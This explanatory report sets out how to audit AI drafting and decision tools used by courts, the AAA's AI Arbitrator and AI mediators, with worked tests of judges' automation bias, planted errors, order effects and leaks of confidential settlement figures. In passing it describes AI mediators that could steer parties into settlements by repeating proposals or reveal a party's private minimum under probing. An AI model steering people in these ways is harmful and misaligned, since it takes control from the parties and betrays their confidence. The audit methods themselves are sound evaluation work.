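The invented court can copy the Dane County design. For a month, the assistant drafts a decision for every claim, but in 200 randomly chosen claims the software hides the draft until the judge has signed her own decision. Suppose the judges' results match the hidden drafts in 170 of those claims (85%), and match the drafts in 194 of another 200 claims (97%) where judges see the draft first.

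Judges would have agreed with most of the drafts anyway, so an override rate of 3% is less alarming than it looks. Seeing the draft changed the result in about 12% of claims, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 18%.

Two experienced judges can then make fresh decisions on the 30 claims where the judge and the hidden draft disagreed, without knowing which result came from the software. If they side with the draft in 25 claims, showing drafts probably improves decisions. If they side with the judge in 25, the drafts are probably leading judges into errors they would otherwise avoid.

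The test adds about 200 hours of work, because each claim decided without a draft takes an hour longer. It is safe to run on live claims because the judges in the hidden-draft group decide in the ordinary way.

### Experiments with AI recommendations and drafts

Much of the evidence on language models in legal work comes from law students. Worledge and colleagues worked with the Los Angeles court on a "Default Assistant" for debt claims in which the defendant hasn't responded. The assistant checks each claim against seven legal requirements and links every recommendation to quoted lines or tables in the file. The researchers trained 66 students and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases with or without the assistant, spending at most ten minutes on each.

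Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting cases where an assisted student followed a wrong recommendation on a point that an unassisted student got right. They found a few such cases across the requirements, but students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

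This is encouraging, though the design of the tool probably helped. It lists seven fixed requirements, so missing evidence shows up as an unmet one. A small-claims draft has no such list, so nothing in it shows that the photograph is missing.

Links to the source may matter more than summaries. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared AI summaries with AI highlighting of legal complaints in an experiment with 206 law students. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

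Errors can also survive into finished work. In another randomised trial, law students completed six legal tasks with an AI tool that looks up legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with the lookup tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones, which the students had the chance to remove but left in.

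The largest experiment with real judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained to use the chatbot used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course.

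Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found little evidence of new gender or religious bias in the judgments' language.

These results show that judges can use AI without an obvious drop in quality, but not how often judges caught its errors. Appeals are a weak test of delegation because a party who doesn't know that a summary omitted her evidence may see no reason to appeal.

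The chat logs are more informative. Mehmood and colleagues classified the judges' requests, including those that handed substantive parts of judicial work to the chatbot. The specific training led judges to use the chatbot more to improve and summarise text and less for open legal questions. An auditor could do the same classification wherever judges use a chatbot, as far as the secrecy of deliberation allows. The method wouldn't work for the drafting assistant, because it produces a full draft without a request from the judge.

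### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Most people are bad at this, so they accept bad advice and reject good advice. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

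Green's second argument is that a promise of human oversight creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a tool that officials would otherwise have to justify. When the tool fails, the vendor and the officials who chose it face less accountability. If the customer in the bathroom claim complained, the court could answer that a judge had approved the decision, and nobody would have to explain why the court had bought software that loses photographs.

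*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges, but having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed at least part of that gap. A reviewer who catches almost no errors could therefore still make a procedure look fairer.

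The second argument is stronger than the first, which is too broad for courts. Judges in Dane County did better than the PSA alone, and students in the Los Angeles study caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But those findings come from particular tools and tasks, and another court can't assume that its judges do as well.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found a similar problem in New York's rules and guidance on legal AI. They require training, checklists and careful review, but there is little evidence of how often the tools fail or how often reviewers notice the failures. When the state's court system approves a tool, the approval means the tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

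### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

One popular remedy is to make judges record their own view before they see the draft. Agudo and colleagues tested this on 150 members of the public, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave the wrong answer in the last case. Of the people who gave their own view first, 66.2% got that case right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's answer.

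The benefit disappeared once the first group saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change it. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI's answer first. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong answer outright. Many of the others must have moved to "medium", which was also wrong, but a count of overrides would have classed them as independent.

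A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who hadn't. When asked to confirm or change the AI's answer, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

Recording a first view may therefore do little to protect the final decision, at least among laypeople, but it would still give the auditor valuable evidence. If a judge notes "about €1,400, tiling incomplete" and later signs an award of €1,800, the auditor can ask why. The note should stay within the judiciary, and a judge must be free to change her mind for good reasons.

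If a judge writes first and AI revises afterwards, the revision may make a good draft worse. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students in which some of the stronger memos got worse when everyone used AI to revise. Students who had used AI early on also did better in a later stage without it, which suggests that AI does not always weaken independent reasoning.

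The evidence for training is better, but only for its effect on how judges use a tool. The Pakistani trial showed that specific training changes what judges ask for, but did not show that it helps them notice errors. PYMNTS reports that more than 45% of judges in a US survey had received no AI training from court administrators.

Limiting judges' caseloads is a plausible safeguard but largely untested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite findings from other fields that workload affects automation bias, but none of the court studies described here varied how many cases a judge had to decide. A court could test this by giving some judges 30 minutes for each draft and others 60.

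Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting a system, a public body would have to show that the system is suitable and that its plan for human oversight works, and then submit this evidence for public approval. No study here shows that such a rule reduces wrong decisions, but the rule would put the burden of proof on the body that chose the system instead of on the judge who has to review six drafts a day.

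### A seeded-error test with twenty judges

A seeded-error test can provide some of that evidence. Because the invented court has only ten judges, ten more join from a neighbouring court that uses the same assistant. Each judge reads 12 drafts based on closed files. Six are sound, and six each contain one planted error that changes the result.

For each file, the auditor gives some judges a sound draft and others a draft containing an error. Otherwise, the flawed drafts might come from harder files. The judges know that they are taking part in a test but not how many drafts contain errors. Planting errors in drafts for live claims would be unacceptable, because a judge might sign a flawed draft.

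The invented results are:

| Drafts | Judge rejected or corrected the result | Judge would have signed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 with a planted error | 78 (65%) | 42 (35%) |
| 120 sound | 12 (10%) | 108 (90%) |

The court required judges to catch at least 80% of planted errors, so they fail the test. The 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 56% to 73%. Allowing for differences between judges would widen it somewhat, but the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

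Williams argues that appropriate reliance consists of how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The auditor needs both rates, because a judge who rejected every draft would catch every error. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well judges can tell flawed drafts from sound ones.

The theory assumes that each draft arouses some level of suspicion, and that a judge rejects it when her suspicion passes a certain line. For sound drafts, suspicion follows a bell curve. For flawed drafts, it follows a curve of the same shape, centred further towards the suspicious end. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′:

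d′ = z(share of flawed drafts rejected) − z(share of sound drafts rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Judges rejected 10% of sound drafts, so the line lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre for sound drafts. They rejected 65% of flawed drafts, so it lies 0.39 standard deviations below the centre for flawed drafts. Adding the distances gives a d′ of about 1.67. A value of 0 would mean that judges couldn't tell the drafts apart. At a value of 3, they could catch 93% of errors while rejecting only 7% of sound drafts.

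If the court only told its judges to be more suspicious, they could catch 80% of errors at the same sensitivity (d′), but they would also reject about 20% of sound drafts. To catch 80% while still rejecting only 10% of sound drafts, they would need a d′ of about 2.12. Better links from the draft to the evidence might achieve that, but an instruction to be more suspicious probably wouldn't.

Suppose that in 5% of the court's 12,000 claims a year, or 600 claims, the assistant makes an error that would change the result. If judges miss 35% of these errors, 210 go uncorrected. The judges would also wrongly reject about 1,140 of the 11,400 sound drafts. If each of these rejections adds an hour of work, that is about 1,140 extra hours a year.

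Individual scores are much less reliable than the total. If every judge had the same 65% chance of catching each error, two or three of the 20 would still catch no more than two of their six. The court shouldn't discipline anyone over such a score. A score of zero is harder to attribute to chance, because at least one of the 20 judges would get it by chance in only about 4% of such tests.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

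The 65% catch rate depends on which errors the auditor plants. In this test, judges caught 30 of the 60 omissions (50%), such as a missing photograph or defence, and 48 of the 60 visible mistakes (80%), such as a wrong sum.

Williams explains that omissions are harder to find because nothing in the draft points to what is missing. A reader can check a citation or a sum that appears in the draft, but can find an omission only by going back to the file and repeating the work. If 360 of the year's 600 errors were omissions and 240 were visible mistakes, 228 would remain, rather than 210.

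A second reader would help less than a flat 65% catch rate implies, because they would struggle with the same omissions as the first. At 65%, about 74 of the 210 remaining errors would survive. Using separate rates for omissions and visible mistakes, about 100 would survive, and more if both readers overlook the same documents. None of the studies described here tested a second human reader on AI drafts.

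Software can help check citations, but it misses some errors and raises false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) classified citation errors found in real court filings and planted similar ones in 1,300 short excerpts. GPT-5, the best of the five models they tested, found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources, but its overall score implies that more than half of its alarms were false. All five models did poorly on subtle errors. Newer models may do better, so a court should test the one it plans to use.

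The auditor can make planted errors realistic by copying mistakes that language models actually make. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described an AI tool citing real cases for points those cases don't support. Outdated law is another good error to plant. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 problems on Indian contract law, which had changed. Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence to 31.7% of them, often by applying the old rule. The rate was 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

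The best errors to plant in the test are ones the AI assistant has made before. Incident records contain only the errors that somebody noticed, so a test built from them would be too easy. The auditor should therefore ask lawyers to check a random sample of signed decisions against the full case files, and should then plant the kinds of errors that judges missed.

The test may also overstate how well judges catch errors, because they know they are being watched and half of the drafts contain an error. In ordinary work, 19 drafts in 20 are sound, and judges can easily stop looking for errors. Mixing the six flawed drafts with 114 sound ones would be more realistic, but at 30 minutes a draft, each judge would need 60 hours. The court could instead spread a smaller number of planted errors over several months of practice files.

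### Comparing the results with judges who work alone

Judges also make mistakes without AI, so a catch rate of 65% may be less poor than it sounds. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt claims in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment without the Default Assistant, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects of this kind, but the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked. In Posner and Saran's car accident case, human judges applied the expected law only 52% of the time.

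The auditor therefore gives each of the 20 judges six more closed files without a draft. Other judges received these files with a flawed draft, and no judge sees the same file twice. Suppose judges get the crucial point right in 96 of 120 readings (80%) when working alone, compared with 78 of 120 (65%) when the draft got it wrong. The gap of 15 percentage points shows how often the flawed drafts led judges to miss points they would otherwise have found. It measures automation bias more directly than the 35% of errors that judges missed, because they would have missed some of those points even without a draft.

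Over a year, judges working alone would get about 120 of the 600 affected claims wrong, and the assistant's errors add about 90 wrong decisions. Sound drafts may prevent more than 90 wrong decisions in the other 11,400 claims. The assistant would reduce the total number of wrong decisions if judges working alone would get more than about 0.8% of those 11,400 claims wrong and sound drafts prevented all of these mistakes. The threshold rises to about 1.3% if one in 20 of the wrongly rejected sound drafts also leads to a wrong decision.

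The 4% in Los Angeles suggests that judges could easily exceed that threshold, but those reviewers had about four minutes per case, and a judge in the invented court has 90 minutes. The court therefore has to measure its own rate by having experienced judges decide a random sample of old claims from scratch. It should also check who is affected by the remaining errors. Even if the total number of errors falls, people whose main evidence is a photograph could lose more often than before.

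## Adapting the requirements and tests to arbitration and mediation

A judge's authority comes from the state, and litigants usually can't choose who hears their case. An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, which can also specify how the arbitrator works and with what tools. A mediator has no power to decide the dispute, and either party can reject a proposed settlement.

In arbitration, the parties' consent can justify a larger role for AI than many courts would allow, but errors are harder to correct. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident partiality or a refusal to hear material evidence. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law isn't enough, so the tests matter most before the arbitrator signs the award.

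In mediation, control belongs to the parties. The main risk is that the system steers someone into a settlement they would have refused if they had understood their position or known they could say no.

### The AAA's AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers arbitrations, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The AAA limited it to construction disputes between two parties, without live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool to generate awards at a major arbitral institution and reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

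The American Arbitration Association (AAA) *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February, no longer mention construction and apply to any two-party dispute on the AAA's online platform. The table combines these rules with the description of the process on the system's web page, *AI Arbitrator*, also from the AAA.

| Step | Who sees what | Who can change what | What remains untested |
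|---|---|---|---|
| Each side files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities | Both sides know that AI will process them | Either side can refuse at the start; later, a case leaves only if both agree or the AAA finds it unsuitable | Whether parties understand the role they have accepted for AI |
| The AI summarises the submissions and the case | Both sides see the summaries, a timeline and a list of key issues | Both can correct or comment | How many omissions the parties notice |
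| The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list | The arbitrator discloses possible conflicts of interest | A party can object, for example over bias, and the AAA then replaces the arbitrator | How the AI chooses, and whether its choices affect results |
| The AI analyses the key issues | Only the arbitrator sees the analysis | The arbitrator can give the AI feedback | Whether the analysis anchors the arbitrator |
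| The AI drafts an award with brief reasons | Only the arbitrator sees the draft | The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part | How often drafts are wrong |
| The arbitrator signs the award | Both sides see the final award | Afterwards, the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical or calculation errors | How many errors arbitrators catch before signing |

The best transparency measure in this process is the parties' check of the summaries, which the invented court also considered for its drafting assistant. It would give the customer in the bathroom claim a chance to notice the missing photograph. (The builder wouldn't bring that claim here, since filing costs $2,500.) But the AI can still make a mistake after the summary is corrected. If its analysis wrongly treats the photograph as irrelevant, the customer won't see that mistake, and only the arbitrator can correct it.

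The arbitrator has a better opportunity to do so than a judge who receives a finished draft, because the arbitrator can comment on the issues and the analysis first. But the AI still frames the questions, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AI chooses the person who will check its work, which is odd. A selection that favours arbitrators who finish quickly would also tend to favour those who change little, even if nobody intended this. An auditor should ask for the selection criteria and test whether the chosen arbitrators catch planted errors as often as a random sample from the list.

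The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which runs on the same technology as its AI arbitrator and predicts a result from one side's submission. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the two are separate products. But a construction company with many disputes could try ten versions of an argument on the simulator and file the one that did best. To test whether this works, the auditor can use the simulator to revise one side's statement in a set of invented disputes, without adding facts, and see whether the AI arbitrator's draft awards move in that side's favour.

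### What the published results show

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) reports on its web page that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, and describes these figures as early results. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing", so they can't have come from live cases. Neither document gives the number of cases or the method.

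According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Even ten awards would show little about how well the arbitrators review its drafts. If the arbitrators changed none of the ten, the true rate of changes could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence, and it would still be unclear how many drafts had needed changing.

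Experienced construction lawyers tested the system's outputs during 2025. Pipkin recalls in *From Skeptic to Steward* that the developers acted on the group's feedback week after week, but gives no error rates. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The AAA could publish how often each happens without naming anyone, but it should publish the results of a seeded-error test alongside.

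In *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 opinion article from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a supporter of the system raises the worry that arbitrators will rubber-stamp its drafts and answers, "I prefer not to be cynical." The AAA could test for rubber-stamping by running a seeded-error test with 20 arbitrators, using invented construction files and the same five days they would have in a real case. It should also use invented files for any test that withholds drafts at random, because parties to a live case have agreed to a process that includes a draft.

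### How far consent goes

Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. This consent changes what counts as delegation. In the ARIHQ case, the parties had agreed to a human decision, but the court inferred that a machine had made it. Parties to an AAA case have agreed to an AI draft, so using one is no breach. But they have also agreed to and paid for a human review, which they do not get if the arbitrator signs without reading the file.

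An auditor should check that the parties knew what they were agreeing to. The AAA's web page advertises "100% Human Judgment" and describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summaries. Someone who read only that page might not expect a machine to make the preliminary decision. To test this, the auditor can give 50 people the material a new party reads before agreeing and ask them who writes the first version of the award.

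Consent also means less when one side writes the contract. According to Mayer Brown, an AAA representative said of the process that "no one can force you to do it". The rules support this when a contract names only the AAA, because a respondent who refuses the AI process gets an ordinary AAA arbitration. They are less clear when the contract names the AI Arbitrator. If a large builder put such a clause in every subcontract, a small plumbing firm might have to accept it to get the work.

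National law can also limit what the parties can consent to. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in a domestic case. The AAA's human arbitrator nominally meets such a rule, and the seeded-error test shows whether the human role is more than a formality.

A party who suspects that the arbitrator's review of the draft award was a formality will find this hard to prove. The rules bar parties from calling the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify. Parties can request case documents, but the AAA decides which are confidential and doesn't show them the draft award. The AAA should therefore keep a complete decision record and, when a party makes a serious complaint, let an independent reviewer compare the draft with the award. The record has to include the model version because the rules establish which edition of the rules governs a case but don't mention the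 version of the model.

### Two guidelines for arbitrators

Most arbitrators who use AI do so without an institution's purpose-built system. Two sets of guidelines cover what those arbitrators should disclose and what they may delegate to AI. Neither is binding unless the parties or the tribunal adopt it.

The 2024 guidelines of the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) treat disclosure of AI use as generally unnecessary and leave it to be judged case by case. But they require an arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record to tell the parties first and, as far as practical, let them comment. The 2025 guideline of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) leans further towards openness and encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about using AI tools.

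The two bodies largely agree on delegation. CIArb tells arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers to AI. SVAMC bars them from delegating any part of their personal mandate, and adds that AI must not replace their own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. Whether an AAA arbitrator meets SVAMC's standard depends on what they do between receiving the analysis and signing the award.

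If an arbitrator uses a chatbot to summarise 40 exhibits without telling anyone, SVAMC's guidelines could well allow it. Under CIArb's, an auditor would look for a message asking the parties' views and find none. CIArb's approach to disclosure is better for summaries, because the parties know the exhibits but can't correct a summary they haven't been told about.

### Does EU law cover a mediated settlement?

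The EU's AI Act extends its high-risk class for AI systems used by courts to those that dispute resolution bodies use in a similar way. Under Recital 61, this applies when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitral award does.

A mediated settlement is a harder case. Suppose the customer and the builder settle at €1,500 after an AI mediator proposes that sum. The customer could have refused, but once both have signed, they have a contract that either can enforce in court, so the outcome does have legal effects. The recital's wording concerns the outcome and doesn't require that a third party impose it.

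The system's task also matters, as it does for court software. An AI mediator that reads the photograph, considers the builder's duties and proposes €1,500 is interpreting facts and applying law to them. One that only rewrites angry messages in a politer tone does neither, even if a binding settlement follows. A tool that proposes the midpoint between two offers probably falls outside that description too, since it needs no law and hardly any facts.

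This is the most natural reading, but no EU court has confirmed it. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, not on how a particular dispute ends, so a provider can't avoid the question by pointing out that many mediations fail.

### Studies of language models as mediators

*LLMediator* (2023) presented a prototype in which GPT-4 reworded inflammatory messages and either suggested messages to a mediator or sent them itself. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 disputes of four messages each, on matters such as noise and undelivered parcels. For each dispute, a person and GPT-4o separately chose up to three of 13 kinds of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information. Evaluators then compared the choices without knowing which were the model's.

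Evaluators judged the model's choice to be as good as or better than the person's in 62% of disputes, including nine ties. They preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the person's in 19, a gap that chance could easily produce. The result for written messages is much stronger, with the model's message judged better in 60% of disputes and at least as good in 84%.

The people were a weak benchmark, though, because none of them had experience in mediation. Some told a party which side was at fault, and evaluators marked them down for it. One told a man who had posted an embarrassing picture that keeping it online was illegal. A trained mediator would probably have avoided this.

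Later work tests whole conversations. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) built a simulator from 330 real civil disputes, so that researchers can change one factor and see how it affects the outcome. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compared models with human mediators in online quarrels, using another language model to score each attempt from 1 to 10. Scoring with a model makes large tests easier to run, but it risks rewarding a style that language models tend to score highly.

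Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models as mediators in *SoCRATES*. They drew 40 disputes from real public conflicts and had language models play the parties. They kept only disputes that ended in deadlock three times without a mediator, then varied features such as the parties' tempers, cultures and number. A scoring program rated the parties' agreement on each topic, and its ratings correlated at 0.82 with those of two human experts.

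The main measure is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes:

consensus gain = (S_med − S_unmed) / (1 − S_unmed) × 100

Here S_med and S_unmed are the final agreement scores, from 0 to 1, with and without the mediator. If the parties reach 0.40 alone and 0.60 with a mediator, the mediator has closed 0.20 of the 0.60 gap between 0.40 and 1, or 33%. The best model closed about a third of the gap, and results varied sharply with the conditions.

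That is a modest result on deliberately hard cases. Consensus gain also measures only agreement, not whether the settlement was fair or freely reached, so a mediator that wore down the more accommodating party would score well. An auditor therefore can't use a high consensus gain as evidence that the parties kept control, and has to test for steering separately.

### Testing whether secrets stay secret

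Mediators often talk to each side alone. A claimant who demands €6,000 may say in private that she would take €3,000, and the mediator must not pass this on without permission. An AI mediator that holds both private conversations in one sequence of text could reveal the lower figure to the other side. SoCRATES can't measure such leaks, because its mediators never receive the parties' private positions.

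The auditor can write 100 invented disputes in which the claimant tells the system in confidence the lowest amount she would accept and one embarrassing fact. A tester plays the respondent and tries to get the system to reveal them. Some questions should be direct and others indirect, such as whether it would be worth offering €3,500. A program can search the replies for the figure, but a person also has to read them, because "I think she has room to move" reveals nearly as much. If the system reveals a secret in 2 of the 100 disputes, the 95% confidence interval for the disclosure rate is about 0.2% to 7%.

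Secrets can also leak through the proposal itself. To test for this, the auditor uses the paired-file method and changes only the claimant's private minimum. Suppose the system proposes €4,900 on average when her minimum is €4,500, and €4,300 when it is €3,000. Her willingness to accept less has then cost her €600, even though the system never mentioned her minimum.

Human mediators also use private information in this way, and it can help the parties find a deal. So the requirement should depend on what the parties have allowed. If the system promises only to keep her words from the other side, the €600 is not a breach, but she should know before she names a figure that it may affect the proposal. If the system promises that her minimum won't affect the proposal, it has failed.

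The safest design keeps each side's private notes out of the model's input when it writes to the other side or drafts proposals. Ordinary code can then compare the two sides' settlement limits and report only whether they overlap. Each side still learns something about the other from that result, so both should agree to the comparison first.

### An order test

A proposal should not depend on whose statement the system reads first. Tan and colleagues suspected a similar order effect when GPT-4o favoured interventions near the top of the list. To test for this, the auditor writes 100 disputes in which each side's statement makes sense on its own, without phrases such as "in reply to her claim". For each dispute, the system proposes a payment to the claimant once with the claimant's statement first and once with the other side's first.

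In the worked example, the proposed payment averages €5,000 with the claimant's statement first and €4,600 with it second. (All the figures are invented.) Going first seems to be worth €400 to the claimant, but the two averages can't show whether that is chance. For this, the auditor needs the difference within each dispute and how much those 100 differences vary. Suppose their standard deviation is €1,500. The standard error of the average difference is then

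1,500 / √100 = 150

and the 95% interval is roughly €100 to €700. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one test in 100. If the standard deviation were €2,500, the interval would run from about −€100 to €900, and the same two averages would leave the question open.

Part of the variation arises because proposals differ between runs of the same file, and this widens the interval. If the standard deviation between runs is €900, running each order four times and averaging the results would narrow the interval to about €200 to €600, without any new disputes.

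The institution should pass a system only if the whole interval lies within, say, €200 of zero. The system fails this test on either interval. If the institution required only that the gap not be statistically significant, it could pass almost any other system by testing it on just ten disputes.

The auditor should also look at the individual disputes, because the same average shift can come from different patterns that need different repairs. An average of €400 could mean a shift of about €400 in most disputes, or €4,000 in ten large ones and nothing in the other 90.

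Nobody can say which order gives the right payment. Choosing the order at random would stop the system from favouring claimants as a group, but each party's result would still depend on luck. It is better to run both orders every time, show the parties both figures when they differ by more than a set amount, and let them or a human mediator resolve the difference.

The test also matters for arbitration. Under the AAA's schedule, the claimant always files first, so an order effect in the draft awards could favour the same side in every case. The claimant may also file a reply after the respondent. This could strengthen or weaken the effect, so the auditor should include replies in the test files.

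### Do the parties know they can refuse?

A party who thinks a proposal is binding has lost control of the outcome, even though the law lets her refuse. To test for this, the auditor can recruit 60 people who resemble the system's users, take them through an invented dispute, and ask them, once the proposal appears, what will happen if they reject it. If 51 answer correctly, the rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 93%. A system that leaves 15% of users mistaken about this should not go into use until somebody rewrites the screen that presents the proposal.

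People who know they can refuse may still defer to the system. To measure this, the auditor gives 200 volunteers the same poor offer, for example €2,000 when the documents clearly support €5,000. The auditor tells half of them that the AI mediator proposed it and the other half that the opposing party did. If 30 of the first 100 accept and 12 of the second 100 do, attributing the offer to the AI raised acceptance by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 29 points.

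Some of that deference is reasonable, since a neutral mediator's view should count for more than an opponent's. Adding a third group that receives the offer from a human mediator would show whether the AI has more influence than a person in the same role. Either way, €2,000 was a bad proposal, and the auditor should find out how often the system makes bad proposals.

The auditor should also read the messages that follow a refusal. A good system acknowledges the refusal and asks what the party would like to do next. If it repeats the same proposal three times, or warns without giving a basis that a court would probably award less, it is steering the party toward acceptance. Rejecting an offer and leaving the mediation should each take no more clicks than accepting.

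### Auditing without breaking confidentiality

Outsiders could test COMPAS because Florida released its scores and court records. They can't do the same for AI used in arbitration and mediation, because the AAA keeps its cases confidential and mediation depends on people being able to speak freely. Researchers face the same obstacle, so Tan and colleagues wrote their own disputes.

Most of the audit should use invented disputes. They reveal no real person's private information, and the auditor knows every secret in them and can change one fact at a time. They may be tidier than real disputes, but experienced mediators can make them more realistic by adding things that people actually do, such as changing their story halfway through or sending 30 photographs without explanation.

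Real files can show whether the invented ones are realistic, but both sides have to consent. The institution should ask after the case has closed, so nobody fears that refusing will affect the result. Relying on consent also biases the sample. If both sides agree in only 60 of 400 mediations, those 60 probably include too many people who were happy with the outcome and may leave out those who felt pushed into settling.

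The auditor can partly correct for this with statistics that reveal no conversation. For all 400 cases, the institution can record how often the parties settled, how long the case took and how often someone left after a proposal. If the 60 consented cases settled far more often than the rest, the auditor shouldn't generalise from them. A program running on the institution's computers can also search every case for private figures that appear in messages to the other side, and report only the total. Parties should be told about these checks before the mediation starts, because a promise of confidentiality that omits them would mislead people about who or what reads their words.

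## Judging the results and deciding whether the system may be used

When the tests are over, somebody has to decide whether the court may go on using the drafting assistant. Its invented results are mixed:

| Requirement | Result | Pass mark | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records are complete | 6 of 300 incomplete (2%) | 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are incomplete | 0.7% to 4.3% | Pass |
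| Surnames have no effect | Drafts with foreign surnames worse in a net 7 of 200 pairs (3.5%) | No effect beyond rerun noise | 0.6% to 6.4% | Narrow fail |
| Corrections carry through | 91 of 100 | At least 95 of 100 | 84% to 96% | Fail |
| Judges catch planted errors | 78 of 120 (65%) | At least 80% | 56% to 73% | Clear fail |

Combining these four results into a single score could hide a serious failure. If the surname test counts as 95.5%, because the outcome stayed the same in 191 of 200 pairs, the average is about 87%, even though judges signed more than a third of the flawed drafts. A provider could also raise the average by fixing only what is easiest. Perfect results for records and corrections would bring it to 90% without making judges any more likely to notice a missing photograph.

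The requirements protect people from different harms, so a strong result on one can't make up for a failure on another. A complete record may help the customer in the bathroom claim win an appeal, but it doesn't stop the judge from signing the wrong award. The court should use the system only if it passes every requirement that rests on a legal duty.

It does make sense to combine results by following one kind of error through the process. Suppose summaries omit 100 important documents. Judges notice 50 of the omissions, and the correction reaches the whole draft in 80% of those cases, so only 40 of the 100 drafts end up consistent with the evidence. (Judges may repair a few more when they reread the draft.)

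OXREC, which the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending when advising courts, had a similarly mixed result. The Dutch justice inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found that the service was open about its tools and that the formula was public and fairly simple. But the software had been wrong since 2018. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and it used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the published 0.571, as Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) explains. The inspectorate estimated from simulations that a correct version would have put about 21% of people in a different category for general reoffending. Publishing the formula made the wrong weight easy to find, but only for someone who compared the formula with the software.

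### Results close to the pass mark

The catch rate clearly fails because its whole interval lies below 80%. The surname and correction results are less certain. The assistant's true correction rate could be 95%, and the surname result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level if one more pair had gone the other way.

Before testing, the court should decide whether inconclusive results will count for or against the system. They should count against it, because litigants can't choose a different court. This rule will sometimes keep out a good system, and the remedy is a larger test.

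The court could judge the surname retest by the same kind of pass mark as the order test for AI mediators. With 1,300 new pairs, the whole 95% interval would have to lie within 1.5 percentage points of zero. A system with no surname effect would almost always pass, and one with half the effect seen so far almost never would. The margin allows for the limits of the test but doesn't make a small amount of discrimination acceptable, so the provider still has to remove any consistent effect the auditor finds within it.

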